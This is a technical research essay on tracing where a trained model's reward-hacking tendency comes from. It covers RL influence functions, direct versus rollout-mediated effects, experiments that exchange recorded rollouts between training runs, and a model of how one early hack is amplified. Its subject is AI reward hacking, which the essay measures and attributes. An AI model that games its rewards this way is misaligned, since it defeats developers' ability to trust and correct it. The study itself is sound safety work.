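$$-\nabla f(\theta_{\text{final}})^\top\; C_T \cdots C_{k+1}\; A_k^{(M)} \cdots A_k^{(l+1)}\; \frac{\eta_k}{b} \nabla_\theta \ell\big(\theta_k^{(l-1)}, z\big).$$

Liu and colleagues use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of removing the sample. The matrices for round $k$ contain no $B$, because that round's rollouts already existed when the learner trained on $z$.

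For full removal, this formula is only a first-order approximation. Liu and colleagues prove that its error in the final parameters is at most a constant divided by $M^2b^2$ if the learning rate is small enough relative to the number of remaining rounds. Their proof follows the average update and ignores the randomness of individual minibatches.

### One backward pass

These matrices are far too large to store for a neural network, so the algorithm works backwards with a single vector $U$, which starts as $\nabla f(\theta_{\text{final}})$. Going back through a gradient step replaces $U$ with $A^\top U$. Software can compute this product without constructing the Hessian. The sampling part is

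$$B^\top U = \sum_{x \in D} \Big[-\frac{\eta}{b}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, x) \cdot U\Big]\, \nabla_\theta \log P(x \mid \theta).$$

The bracket estimates how training on $x$ changes the final outcome. The sum is therefore a policy gradient in which each rollout's "reward" is this estimated effect. If $f$ is the hack rate, the sum points towards policies that generate more of the rollouts that later increase hacking.

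The algorithm collects these sums over a round and adds them to $U$ at the round's start. At the step that used $z$, the influence is $-\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z) \cdot U$. One pass computes the influence of every sample in the run if the parameters and minibatch of each step are available. A pass without the sampling sums gives the direct effect, and subtracting the direct effect from the full influence gives the rollout-mediated effect.

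In practice, Liu and colleagues replace $\nabla \log P$ with the gradient of the action's log-probability, $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This leaves out the policy's influence on which situations arise, such as the different positions a simulated robot reaches when it moves differently. This problem doesn't arise when a language model answers prompts from a fixed list and the whole answer counts as a single action.

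Rare behaviour causes another difficulty, because a recorded group with no hacks gives no information about what training on a hack would have done. The estimate of $B$ may be right on average over many runs, but a developer usually has only one run.

### A check against exact effects

The exact effects are known for Rege's two-round bandit, so one can compare the approximation with them. RL-IF applies to the bandit if the bandit's own update replaces the loss gradient. The first hack raises the hack probability from 1/4 to 1/2. If the recorded second attempt then earns a reward, whether as a hack or as an honest solution, the matrices reduce to the numbers $A = 1 - \eta$ and $B = \eta$, where $\eta$ is the second step size. Multiplying each number by $\ln 3$, the effect of the first hack's weight on the logit, and by the slope of the hack probability at the end of the run gives the estimated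 effects.

| Second step size | Direct, estimated | Direct, exact | Mediated, estimated | Mediated, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.245 | +0.245 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| 2 | −0.019 | −0.012 | +0.039 | +0.258 |

The estimates match the exact values when the step is small. With a large step, RL-IF still gets both signs right but estimates the rollout-mediated effect at only about a seventh of its exact size. Replacing a second hack with an honest solution would lower the final hack probability from 0.98 to 0.02. RL-IF estimates this change from the slope at the recorded endpoint, where the probability is close to 0 or 1 and the curve is nearly flat. It can therefore badly underestimate the rollout-mediated effect in the cases where that effect is largest.

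### Tests against retraining

Liu and colleagues compared a TracIn score, RL-IF without the sampling term and full RL-IF with the results of actual retraining. Removing a single sample usually changes the final policy less than random variation between runs does, so they removed groups of samples in two simulated locomotion tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. They trained for two consecutive rounds, chose 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples each, and retrained 32 times without each subset. The altered policies generated their own later rollouts. The *linear data modeling score* is the rank correlation, across subsets, between the sum of the estimated influences and the average change in outcome.

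In FrozenLake, they instead estimated the effects of removing individual samples, again over two rounds with new rollouts, using 256 retraining runs. The figures for this task are Pearson correlations. The table gives means and standard errors across random seeds.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF without sampling | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
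| Full RL-IF | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

Adding the sampling term made almost no difference on Ant and HalfCheetah. On FrozenLake, it raised the correlation by 0.226, and the version without it did slightly worse than TracIn. But the standard errors are large. If the errors of the two RL-IF versions were independent, the improvement would be only about 1.4 standard errors. A paired comparison could be more precise if the versions share random seeds, as they may, but the paper does not report one.

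The *computed* sampling term was small in the locomotion results. It is less clear that the actual sampling effect was small, because even the full estimates explain less than 5 percent of the variance in the ranking. A more direct test would remove the same samples, retrain once with recorded rollouts and once with new ones, and compare the outcomes.

The optimizer may also have affected the comparison. FrozenLake, which showed the clearest sampling effect, used plain gradient descent, as the formulas assume. Ant and HalfCheetah used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Small gradients can then produce much larger steps than the formulas predict, which makes the computed $B$ too small.

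Liu and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by measuring the largest curvature of the loss $\Lambda$, the typical size of the score function $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$, and the learning rate $\eta$. They combine these into the ratio $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}/\Lambda$:

| Task | $\Lambda$ | $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ | $\eta$ | $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}/\Lambda$ | $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
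| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 | 0.012 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 | 0.0012 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.0012 |

The ratio for FrozenLake is about 18,000 times that for Ant, but most of this gap comes from dividing by the curvature. In the paper's proof, the size of $B$ in one step is at most $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ times a bound on the loss gradient. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives $\eta\sqrt{L_{\max}}$, which is only ten times as large for FrozenLake as for the other two tasks. The diagnostic is consistent with the three results, but three tasks are too few to establish it as a predictor.

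### Filtering with the direct effect alone

Liu and colleagues concluded that the optimization-only version is usually good enough and built a filtering method, RINSE, on it. RINSE trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the samples, and discards some of those with the most harmful scores. It then returns to the starting checkpoint and retrains on the remaining recorded rollouts.

Across six control tasks, RINSE needed 42.8 percent fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO to reach the same performance. On Ant, its best average return was 1,643, compared with 862 for Hu and colleagues' filter and 734 for standard training. RINSE's extra computation offset part of the gain, and on Ant and FrozenLake it took slightly longer overall than standard PPO. In the toxicity task with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard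 training.

These gains are compatible with a large rollout-mediated effect. RINSE retrains on recorded rollouts, so the outcome it is meant to improve within each window also comes from a replay. The direct effect would therefore be the right quantity for choosing samples even if the rollout-mediated effect were much larger.

### Is the sampling effect usually small?

Liu and colleagues also support this conclusion with a theorem. Over $H$ later rounds, the difference between the full product and the product of $A$ matrices satisfies

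$$\Big\| \prod_t C_t - \prod_t A_t \Big\| \le \big(e^\alpha H^\alpha - 1\big) \prod_t \|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2},$$

where $G$ bounds the size of the loss gradient. They describe the sampling effect as a controlled perturbation whose bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. That holds when $\alpha(1 + \log H)$ is small, which requires a small $G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\,\eta_0$ as well as a small $\eta_0\Lambda$. After 100 rounds, the factor in parentheses is about 0.06 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 0.75 for $\alpha = 0.1$. For $\alpha = 1$, it is 271, and the bound no longer says anything useful.

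The theorem also assumes that the learning rate falls as $\eta_t = \eta_0 / (M(t-k))$, so the rate ten rounds after the episode is a tenth of the rate one round after it. Later rollouts therefore affect the learner less and less. If the sampling term can instead add a constant 1 percent per round, the general version of the bound allows it to reach 10 percent of the optimization term after 10 rounds and 170 percent after 100. The paper's hyperparameter list gives one learning rate per task and no decay schedule.

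Ant does not meet the theorem's condition $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$. PPO passed over each round's data 20 times, so it took at least 20 gradient steps per round. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a curvature of 2,400, $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least $20 \times 0.0001 \times 2400 = 4.8$. High curvature also loosens the bound, but it makes the sampling effect look smaller in the diagnostic ratio. The theorem therefore does not explain why the sampling term made so little difference on Ant.

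Even where the bound is tight, it compares the sampling term with a product of matrix norms, not with the direct effect of a particular episode. Suppose later training preserves a difference in one parameter but shrinks a difference in another to a tenth of its size. The norm of the product is 1. If an episode moved only the second parameter, and moved it by 1, its direct effect is 0.1. A sampling term of 0.06 would then be small relative to the norm but more than half the direct effect.

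The tests also lasted only two rounds, which leaves one round of new rollouts in which a sampling effect from the first could appear. In the exactly solvable bandit with a step size of 0.01, replay captures 99 percent of the influence after one further round but only 37 percent after 100. A two-round test of that bandit would also make the sampling effect look negligible.

Finally, the outcome in these tests was a surrogate for return, not a disposition. For a small parameter change, Liu and colleagues show that their surrogate tracks the change in the final policy's expected return. RL-IF could use the hack rate instead, whose gradient is

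$$\nabla f(\theta) = E_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[h(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

averaged over held-out tasks $x$, with $h(y) = 1$ if a judge labels answer $y$ a hack and 0 otherwise. This gradient is easy to define but noisy if the final model rarely hacks. The relative size of the two paths could also differ from that for return, because a rare hack can depend heavily on whether later rollouts contain more hacks to reinforce.

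An episode with a high score would not necessarily contain a hack. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested influence functions on language models after retraining confirmed that particular sentences had taught a grammatical pattern or fact. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact. Similarly, an honest program could receive a high score for the hack rate because it shares some other feature with hacks.

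Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant and how to extend their method beyond PPO-style training. The sampling effect may dominate in long training of language models on problems with checkable answers. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found a "winner-take-all" pattern in such training. Models improved on problems they could already solve often, while correct solutions to other problems became less likely. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the combination of interference between problems and on-policy sampling, which provides little signal for solutions the model rarely produces. Their experiments measure the effects of whole training runs, not single episodes, but they suggest that sampling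 effects can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

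## Measuring the effects by exchanging rollouts between runs

An experimenter who can do some retraining can run all four combinations of episode weight and later rollouts instead of estimating the two effects from gradients.

### Steps, records and cost

The experiment forks a run at the update that contains the episode:

1. Save the learner just before that update, with its optimizer state and the state of its random number generators.
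2. Make two copies. One applies the update with the episode at full weight, the other with the episode at zero weight.
3. Let each copy finish training on its own rollouts, and record both streams.
4. Restore the checkpoint twice more. Train a learner that keeps the episode on the stream from the run without it, which gives $Y(1, M(0))$. Train a learner that skips the episode on the stream from the run with it, which gives $Y(0, M(1))$.
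5. Measure the hack rate of all four final models on the same held-out tasks.

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) archived whole language-model runs by saving every batch of prompts and answers in order, the rewards, and the probability of each sampled token. Exchanging rollouts also requires a record of which minibatch each answer appeared in, any sampling masks and, under PPO, the advantages. One of their runs had 1,000 steps of 4,096 answers, or about 4.1 million in total. If answers average 1,000 tokens, the tokens and their probabilities take up about 33 gigabytes at four bytes per number, which is easy to store.

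Crossed runs generate no text, so by the timings Zhu and colleagues reported, a crossed round would take about a tenth as long as an ordinary one. A developer who has already recorded the original run needs one more ordinary run and two crossed runs. All three together would take about 1.2 times as long as one ordinary run.

No patient can be in the state $Y(1, M(0))$ because the same body determines the protein level and responds to it. In training, later rollouts reach the learner only as a batch that the code passes to the update, so the experimenter can replace that batch with one saved from another run. Separable effects require splitting the treatment into components, whereas here the experimenter copies the learner.

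The method still assumes that reading a batch from a file changes nothing else. One can test this by restoring the checkpoint and training again on the run's own recorded stream. This *self-replay* should end at the same final model as the original run, and any difference comes from the procedure.

### Random seeds and minibatch order

Randomness enters a run when the policy samples its answers and when the code shuffles them into minibatches. The order of the minibatches in one round affects the parameters, and through them both the next rollouts (the mediator) and the final model (the outcome), so it is a common cause of the two.

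Suppose shuffling produces one of two equally likely orders. A sampler that used the first order writes hacks in the next round, and only a trainee that also used the first order learns from them. The trainee's final hack rate is 40 percent when both used the first order and zero otherwise. In an ordinary run, the sampler and trainee are the same learner, so they always share an order and the average rate is 20 percent. If the trainee shuffles afresh, both use the first order only a quarter of the time, and the average is 10 percent. A replay with new shuffling would therefore show a drop of 10 percentage points even if the experimenter had removed nothing.

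Reusing the recorded order solves this problem. The order then counts as part of the mediator, the final model is a fixed function of the episode's weight and the record, and

$$E[Y(x, M(x'))] = \sum_m Y(x, m)\, P(M(x') = m).$$

The right-hand side contains only the distribution of $M(x')$, so natural and interventional effects agree in expectation. They also agree if the minibatch order affects the outcome by the same amount whatever the rollouts contain. A run that makes one update per batch has no minibatch order to record.

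Rounding errors are harder to reproduce, since parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. In an ordinary run, the rounding errors that affect the learner also affect the rollouts it trains on, while in a crossed run the learner trains on saved rollouts with new rounding errors. The experimenter can remove this difference by using self-replays for $Y(1, M(1))$ and $Y(0, M(0))$, so that all four final models come from learners that read their rollouts from a file. This adds two runs, which take little compute.

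The two branches can share their sampling seeds or use independent ones. By the equation above, this choice does not affect any of the four averages, but it does affect the noise. The two-round bandit with the smaller second step shows how much:

| | Total direct effect | Pure indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 22.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Standard deviation, independent seeds | 0.6 points | 7.0 points |
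| Standard deviation, shared seeds | 0.6 points | 4.6 points |

The direct effect compares two learners that train on the same stream, so most of the randomness cancels, and a single stream is enough to measure it with a standard error of a tenth of its size. The indirect effect compares learners that train on different streams, and measuring it as precisely would take about 700 pairs of streams with independent seeds, or 300 with shared seeds. Sharing seeds would help less for language models.

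An exchange experiment can therefore estimate the direct effect precisely long before it can show whether there is any rollout-mediated effect. With only a few streams, the lack of a statistically significant mediated effect is weak evidence that the effect is small.

### One episode against the noise between runs

Liu and colleagues found that noise between runs easily hides the effect of removing one sample. Suppose final hack rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ points, and one episode changes the average by 0.01 points. With independent runs, measuring the total effect to a standard error $s$ takes $2\sigma^2/s^2$ runs in each branch. A standard error of half the effect, or 0.005 points, would take 320,000 runs in each branch.

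If the effects of similar episodes added up, removing 100 of them together would change the average by one point. 32 runs per branch would then be enough, because the number of runs needed would fall with the square of the group's size.

But removing a group of episodes doesn't measure the same thing as removing one. The effects of near copies do not add up, so the joint effect of 100 of them, divided by 100, may not equal the effect of any one. Removing more episodes also moves the learners further apart, which tends to increase the mediated interaction, so the two ways of dividing the total effect may disagree about a group even if they agree about each member. Removing every hack from a round tests whether those hacks mattered, while removing a random sample of episodes mostly tests whether scores can rank mixed groups. In Liu and colleagues' locomotion tests, each random subset was as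 large as a full round of rollouts.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and an item's influence as the change in that distribution from removing the item. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A good method should predict the new distribution, even though it cannot predict the result of one retrained model.

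The change may be in the spread of outcomes rather than their average. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more uncertain. The second point had the largest influence by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

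Their experiments use fixed datasets, where the randomness comes from initialization and batching, but the idea also applies well to reward hacking. Suppose a run ends with a hack rate of either 2 or 80 percent, depending on whether the model learns to hack. An episode that raises the share of hacking runs from 10 to 15 percent raises the mean hack rate by 3.9 points, but it changes most runs very little and a few by a lot. An exchange experiment should therefore report the distribution of hack rates for each of the four combinations. Differences in variance split into direct and indirect parts that add up to the total, as differences in means do, but the direct and indirect Wasserstein distances can add up to more than the total distance.

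### Agents that learn from another agent's experience

The main objection to crossed runs is that the trainee learns *off-policy*, from rollouts that another policy produced. Under $M(1)$, the learner that kept the episode trains on its own rollouts, while the learner that skipped it trains on another policy's. The difference between the two learners could then include some harm from off-policy training.

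Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this loss in performance can be very large. They paired an active agent, which played Atari video games, with a passive agent that trained on the same batches in the same order but never chose the actions. They based this "tandem" design on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled its own movement developed adequate vision.

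Both agents used Double DQN, an algorithm that predicts the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They differed only in their random initial weights. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of the states in the data.

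A second design, the *forked tandem*, is closer to a crossed run. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of its budget, copied it, froze the original and trained the copy further on data from the frozen policy. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with identical weights.

Their explanation is that a neural network trained on a narrow set of actions makes bad guesses about actions that rarely occur in the data. An active agent that overrates an action will try it and be disappointed, while a passive agent never finds out. Several results support this:

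- The gap narrowed when the active agent acted more randomly and so covered more actions.
- It nearly remained when the passive agent received the active agent's own prediction targets, so errors that feed on the learner's own predictions are not the main cause.
- It disappeared when the two networks shared all layers except the last.

The gap also shrank substantially when the passive agent generated 10 to 20 percent of its own training data, and it disappeared when the agent generated half. This remedy would spoil an exchange experiment, however, because the trainee's own rollouts would reintroduce part of the rollout-mediated effect.

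Later work found the same problem in other settings. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a single update on 32 recorded steps changes the preferred action in a significant share of all states, which helps explain how two agents can diverge. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a passive agent that generated 10 percent of the data still did significantly worse than its partner. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), Chen, Shi and colleagues repeated the tandem design on 31 simulated tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The tandem agents again did worse. A related offline agent recovered the active agent's performance when it could collect its own new data, equal to 6 percent of its dataset.

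All these agents learn to predict future reward, and they fail mainly by overestimating the reward from actions that are rare in their training data. A language model trained with GRPO does not learn to predict future reward, so the result does not directly apply to it.

### Replaying a language-model run

Sheng and colleagues ran the corresponding test on language models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO, then restarted from the same base model and applied the same updates to the archived answers in the original order. This self-replay of a whole run should have reproduced the original. The replayed model's accuracy improved at first but had fallen almost to zero by step 100.

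They trace the collapse to the baseline, the average reward that the algorithm subtracts from each answer's reward. Let $\pi$ be the policy that wrote the answers to a prompt, $p$ its success rate, $\pi^+$ the distribution of its correct answers, and $\hat\pi$ the replayed policy. Apart from a weight for each prompt, the average replay update increases

$$p\,\big[-\text{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, \hat\pi) + \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big].$$

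The first term pulls the replayed policy towards the correct answers. The second term, which comes from the baseline, pushes the replayed policy away from the policy that generated the answers. This push is zero while the two policies are identical, but once a rounding error makes them differ, the push increases the difference. In a second experiment with a smaller model, the divergence between the policies grew by several orders of magnitude as accuracy collapsed.

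Replay does not always collapse. In an image-classification task with 1,024 sampled answers per image, the same kind of replay ended within 0.6 percentage points of the original run. Sheng and colleagues also found a stable alternative for language models, which ignores the rewards and trains the model to imitate every archived answer, right or wrong. With one update per batch, this method stayed within about one percentage point of the original learning curve, on average, on each of four benchmarks. But imitation cannot replace the original update in an exchange experiment, because it pulls every trainee towards the same sampler and so would tend to erase the direct effect the experiment is meant to measure.

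The baseline also affects how the total effect divides into direct and rollout-mediated parts. In ordinary training, where a learner samples its own answers, the baseline's contribution to the update averages to zero. If the trainee's parameters instead differ from the sampler's by a small $\Delta$, the baseline's push is approximately $pF\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. To first order, the push therefore changes the direct effect and changes the rollout-mediated effect by the opposite amount, so the total stays the same.

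### Whose probabilities to use

In a crossed run with PPO or GRPO, the experimenter can keep the sampler's recorded probabilities in the denominator of the probability ratio or replace them with probabilities computed from the trainee's parameters at the start of each round.

With recomputed probabilities, the ratio starts at 1, and the update treats the batch as if the trainee had generated it. The ratio then corrects only for the trainee's drift over several steps on one batch, which is its normal purpose in these algorithms, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains. Rege's bandit update likewise divides by the replayed learner's own current probability.

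With recorded probabilities, the ratio gives more weight to answers that the trainee would have written more often than the sampler, which makes replay more stable. When Sheng and colleagues weighted each token by its ratio, capped at 2, the replay followed the original run until about step 600, then its accuracy dropped sharply. But the weighting undoes part of the exchange. With exact ratios for whole answers and no cap, the average update equals the one the trainee would have received from its own rollouts. The rollout-mediated effect would then seem to vanish, because the weighting has moved it into the direct effect.

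The exactly solvable bandit from the discussion of small steps shows how much this can matter. With a step size of 0.01 and 100 later rounds, the direct share of the influence is:

| Rule for the crossed run | Direct share |
|---|---|
| Trainee's own probabilities, no baseline | 37% |
| Trainee's own probabilities, baseline of 0.5 | 61% |
| Sampler's recorded probabilities | 100% |

The total influence is the same in all three rows. With recorded probabilities, both learners add the same amount to their logits in every round, so the gap between them never changes and replay captures the total influence.

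Recomputing the probabilities is better for separating learning from sampling, because it leaves the effect of different rollouts in the rollout-mediated path. Recorded probabilities are better for predicting the total effect from a replay. Liu and colleagues' filtering method retrains with the recorded ratio and adds a KL penalty to limit drift. Their optimization term also contains this ratio, so it does not correspond exactly to a replay with recomputed probabilities.

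### How large the disturbance is for one episode

Tandem agents start from unrelated weights, whereas the learners in an exchange experiment initially differ by one episode's contribution to one update. The learners also stay closer to each other than the agents in a forked tandem do, because the sampler keeps training on the same data as the trainee, while in a forked tandem it is frozen.

The divergence between two nearby policies is approximately $\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$. Halving the change in the episode's weight halves the direct effect but cuts this divergence to a quarter. Problems that grow with the divergence, such as text that the trainee would almost never write, therefore become negligible relative to the direct effect as the change shrinks. The baseline's push is proportional to $\Delta$, so it shrinks only as fast as the direct effect and remains part of what replay measures.

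Language-model training also tolerates some mismatch. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), raising the limit on rollout staleness from 4 to 8 made no difference to performance, although training closer to on-policy reached a higher ceiling. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that matches or beats GRPO on mathematics and programming. But these results concern overall performance, and an error too small to affect it could still be larger than one episode's effect.

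Running both crossed combinations partly protects against the mismatch that arises when a model learns from another run's rollouts. Suppose the mismatch lowers the hack rate by 1 point in each crossed run. The estimated total direct effect is then 1 point too high and the pure direct effect 1 point too low, so their average is correct. Their difference, the estimated mediated interaction, is 2 points too high, so an apparent interaction may only reflect the mismatch. The errors cancel in the average only if the mismatch has the same effect in both crossed runs, which is more plausible for one episode than for a large group of episodes.

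A small initial difference can still grow over a long run. If training on shared rollouts enlarges it by 5 percent per round, it is about 130 times as large after 100 rounds. Rounding errors grow in the same way, and Sheng and colleagues' replay collapsed without any change to the data. The experimenter should therefore repeat the self-replay several times and compare the spread of its results with the estimated direct effect. If the spread is as large as the effect, it can help to run more repetitions, use exactly reproducible arithmetic, or end the exchange before the learners have drifted far apart.

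## Whether the larger path is the origin of a disposition

Suppose an exchange experiment shows that 95 percent of an early hack's effect on the final hack rate passes through later rollouts. Whether the model's tendency to hack originated in those rollouts or in the early episode depends on what "origin" means.

### Three meanings of origin

Someone who asks where a disposition came from may want to know any of the following:

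- **What made the difference?** This asks what would have to be absent for the trained model to lack the disposition, or to have less of it. An episode's total effect answers the question for that episode's weight.
- **What supplied the training signal?** This asks which episodes' gradients moved the parameters towards the behaviour in the run that actually took place, and which rewards gave those gradients their sign.
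- **Where did the behaviour first appear?** The answer could be a particular rollout, the model before reinforcement learning, or a text in its pretraining data.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how the answers can differ in a real case. It traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI first clearly noticed the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent, but it may have started earlier. The signal came from a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. Developers then reinforced the habit by reusing model outputs that contained the words as training examples. OpenAI calls the reward the root cause, which implies that the habit would not have developed without it. This is plausible, but the article does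 not report retraining a model without the reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* separates the training signal from the first appearance mathematically. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs that show a behaviour and 0 for all others, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. The rate of the behaviour then changes by

$$\Delta E[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

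with the covariance taken over the outputs of the policy before the update. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The covariance can be positive even if the reward never refers to the behaviour, as with the goblins. If no possible output shows the behaviour, the covariance is zero, so reinforcement alone cannot make it appear.

### An amplification model

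The following model describes how the rollout-mediated share of an early episode's effect changes over a run. It is an original calculation from standard facts about policy gradients, not a published result.

There is one task with two actions, a hack and an honest attempt. The hack has probability $p$ and logit $z$, and on average it earns $\delta$ more reward. Measured against the policy's average reward, a hack has advantage $(1-p)\delta$ and an honest attempt has advantage $-p\delta$. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the gradient step for each sampled action. With a single logit, a hack moves $z$ by $\eta(1-p)$ times its advantage, and an honest attempt moves $z$ by $-\eta p$ times its advantage. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average update:

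$$\eta\delta\,\big[\,p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2\,\big] = \eta\delta\, p(1-p).$$

Li's version has a separate logit for each action, which doubles this speed and is equivalent to a larger $\eta$. The result also agrees with *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), where the expected gradient for an action is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

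The logit moves slowly while hacks are rare, because the policy seldom samples one. It slows down again once hacks are common, because a hack then gets little more than the average reward.

Now suppose an early episode adds a small amount $\Delta_0$ to the logit. This is equivalent to a head start of $\Delta_0 / [\eta\delta\, p_0(1-p_0)]$ rounds. The learner keeps its lead in rounds, and at round $T$ its lead in logit is that number of rounds times the current speed:

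$$\Delta_T = \Delta_0\, \frac{p_T(1-p_T)}{p_0(1-p_0)}.$$

Replay gives a different result. Suppose a learner with hack probability $q$ trains on rollouts from a policy with hack probability $p$, using the recorded advantages and no probability ratios. Its average update is

$$\eta\delta\,\big[\,p(1-p)(1-q) + (1-p)\,p\,q\,\big] = \eta\delta\, p(1-p).$$

The learner's own probability $q$ cancels because the recorded advantages average to zero. Two learners that train on the same record therefore take equal steps, and the gap between them stays at $\Delta_0$. The direct effect has a multiplier of 1, and the rest of the total is rollout-mediated.

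The table shows the result for a policy that starts with a hack rate of 0.1 percent. The number of rounds assumes $\eta\delta = 1$.

| Final hack rate | Rounds | Total multiplier | Rollout-mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 905 | 9.9 | 90% |
| 50% | 1,013 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 2,026 | 1 | 0% |
| 99.99% | 11,030 | 0.1 | −900% |

All four rows describe the same early nudge. Its total effect grows greatly while the hack rate rises rapidly, then shrinks as both learners approach a hack rate of 100 percent. In the last row, the direct effect is still the full nudge, but changes in later rollouts have cancelled nine tenths of it. For small nudges, the shares are the same for logits and hack rates, because the conversion multiplies every effect by the same slope.

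The differential equation behind the model has an exact solution, which provides a check:

$$2z + e^{z} - e^{-z} = \eta\delta\, t + \text{constant}.$$

For a nudge of 0.001, the exact gap at a hack rate of 50 percent is 0.249, and the formula gives 0.250. Larger nudges need the exact solution. A nudge of 0.1 gives the learner a head start of 95 rounds, so its hack rate is 98.9 percent when the other learner's reaches 50, a total effect of 48.9 points. The direct effect is 2.5 points if both learners train on the rollouts from the run without the nudge, and 0.1 points if both train on the rollouts from the nudged run.

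The size of the multiplier depends on the algorithm. If hacks earn 1 and honest attempts earn 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the speed proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in very large groups, which reduces the multiplier at 50 percent from 250 to 16. In groups of 64, the multiplier is about 64, because most groups contain no hack at first. If nothing is clipped, a replay that uses the sampler's recorded probabilities captures the whole effect, as in the exactly solvable bandit, so the mediated share is always zero.

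### Counting the same change twice

When an early hack makes a later hack more likely, the early hack's mediated effect includes the parameter change from the later hack's gradient. That change is also the later hack's direct effect, so the two effects overlap. The contributions of individual rounds in Rege's analysis overlap in the same way, because each includes the effect of training on that round's rollouts.

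Total effects are therefore not additive across episodes. Suppose one hack adds 1 point to the final hack rate through its own gradient and leads to a second hack, which adds 5 points and would not have happened otherwise. The first hack has a total effect of 6 points and the second has one of 5. These sum to 11, although the hack rate rose by only 6.

In the amplification model the mismatch can be much larger. If the learner skips one round's average update, no matter which round, it stays one round behind and ends where the original learner was one round before the end. Every round therefore has the same total effect, equal to the last step of the run. In the run that stops at 50 percent, the last step raises the logit by about 0.25, so the 1,013 total effects sum to about 253, while the logit rose by 6.9. In the run that continues to 99.9 percent, skipping any single round barely changes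 the final logit, so the total effects sum to only 2.0, while the logit rose by 13.8.

The direct effects add up to the actual change in this model, because each round's step stays at its original size when later rollouts are held fixed. We can use them to answer the question about the training signal. In the run that stops at 50 percent, the last 108 rounds account for two thirds of the change in logit.

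In that run, the first round's effect is 99.6 percent mediated and the last round's is entirely direct, but their total effects are equal. A high mediated share here shows that a round came early, not that it mattered less. A single hack in the first round has about 1,000 times the total effect of one in the last round, but the first round contains only 1/500 as many hacks.

### Discovery by chance

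The amplification model follows the average update, so it leaves out the chance that a run never samples a rare behaviour. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) points out that many of a softmax policy's possible actions lie in the extreme tail of its distribution. Suppose a hack has a probability of one in ten million per answer and a run samples 4.1 million answers, as in the 1,000-step run that Sheng and colleagues archived. If nothing else changes that probability, about a third of such runs will contain the hack. The rest will never reinforce it, even though the model, tasks and rewards are the same.

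Suppose the hack first appears halfway through a run, and rewarding it makes the behaviour ten times more likely. The chance of at least one more hack in the second half is then 87 percent, compared with 19 percent if the training code gives the first hack zero weight. The first hack's own gradient raises the behaviour's probability only to one in a million, so almost all of its effect on the final hack rate passes through later rollouts. But many people would still call this episode the origin, because the behaviour first appeared in training there. We would expect an episode that starts a chain of later hacks to have a large mediated share.

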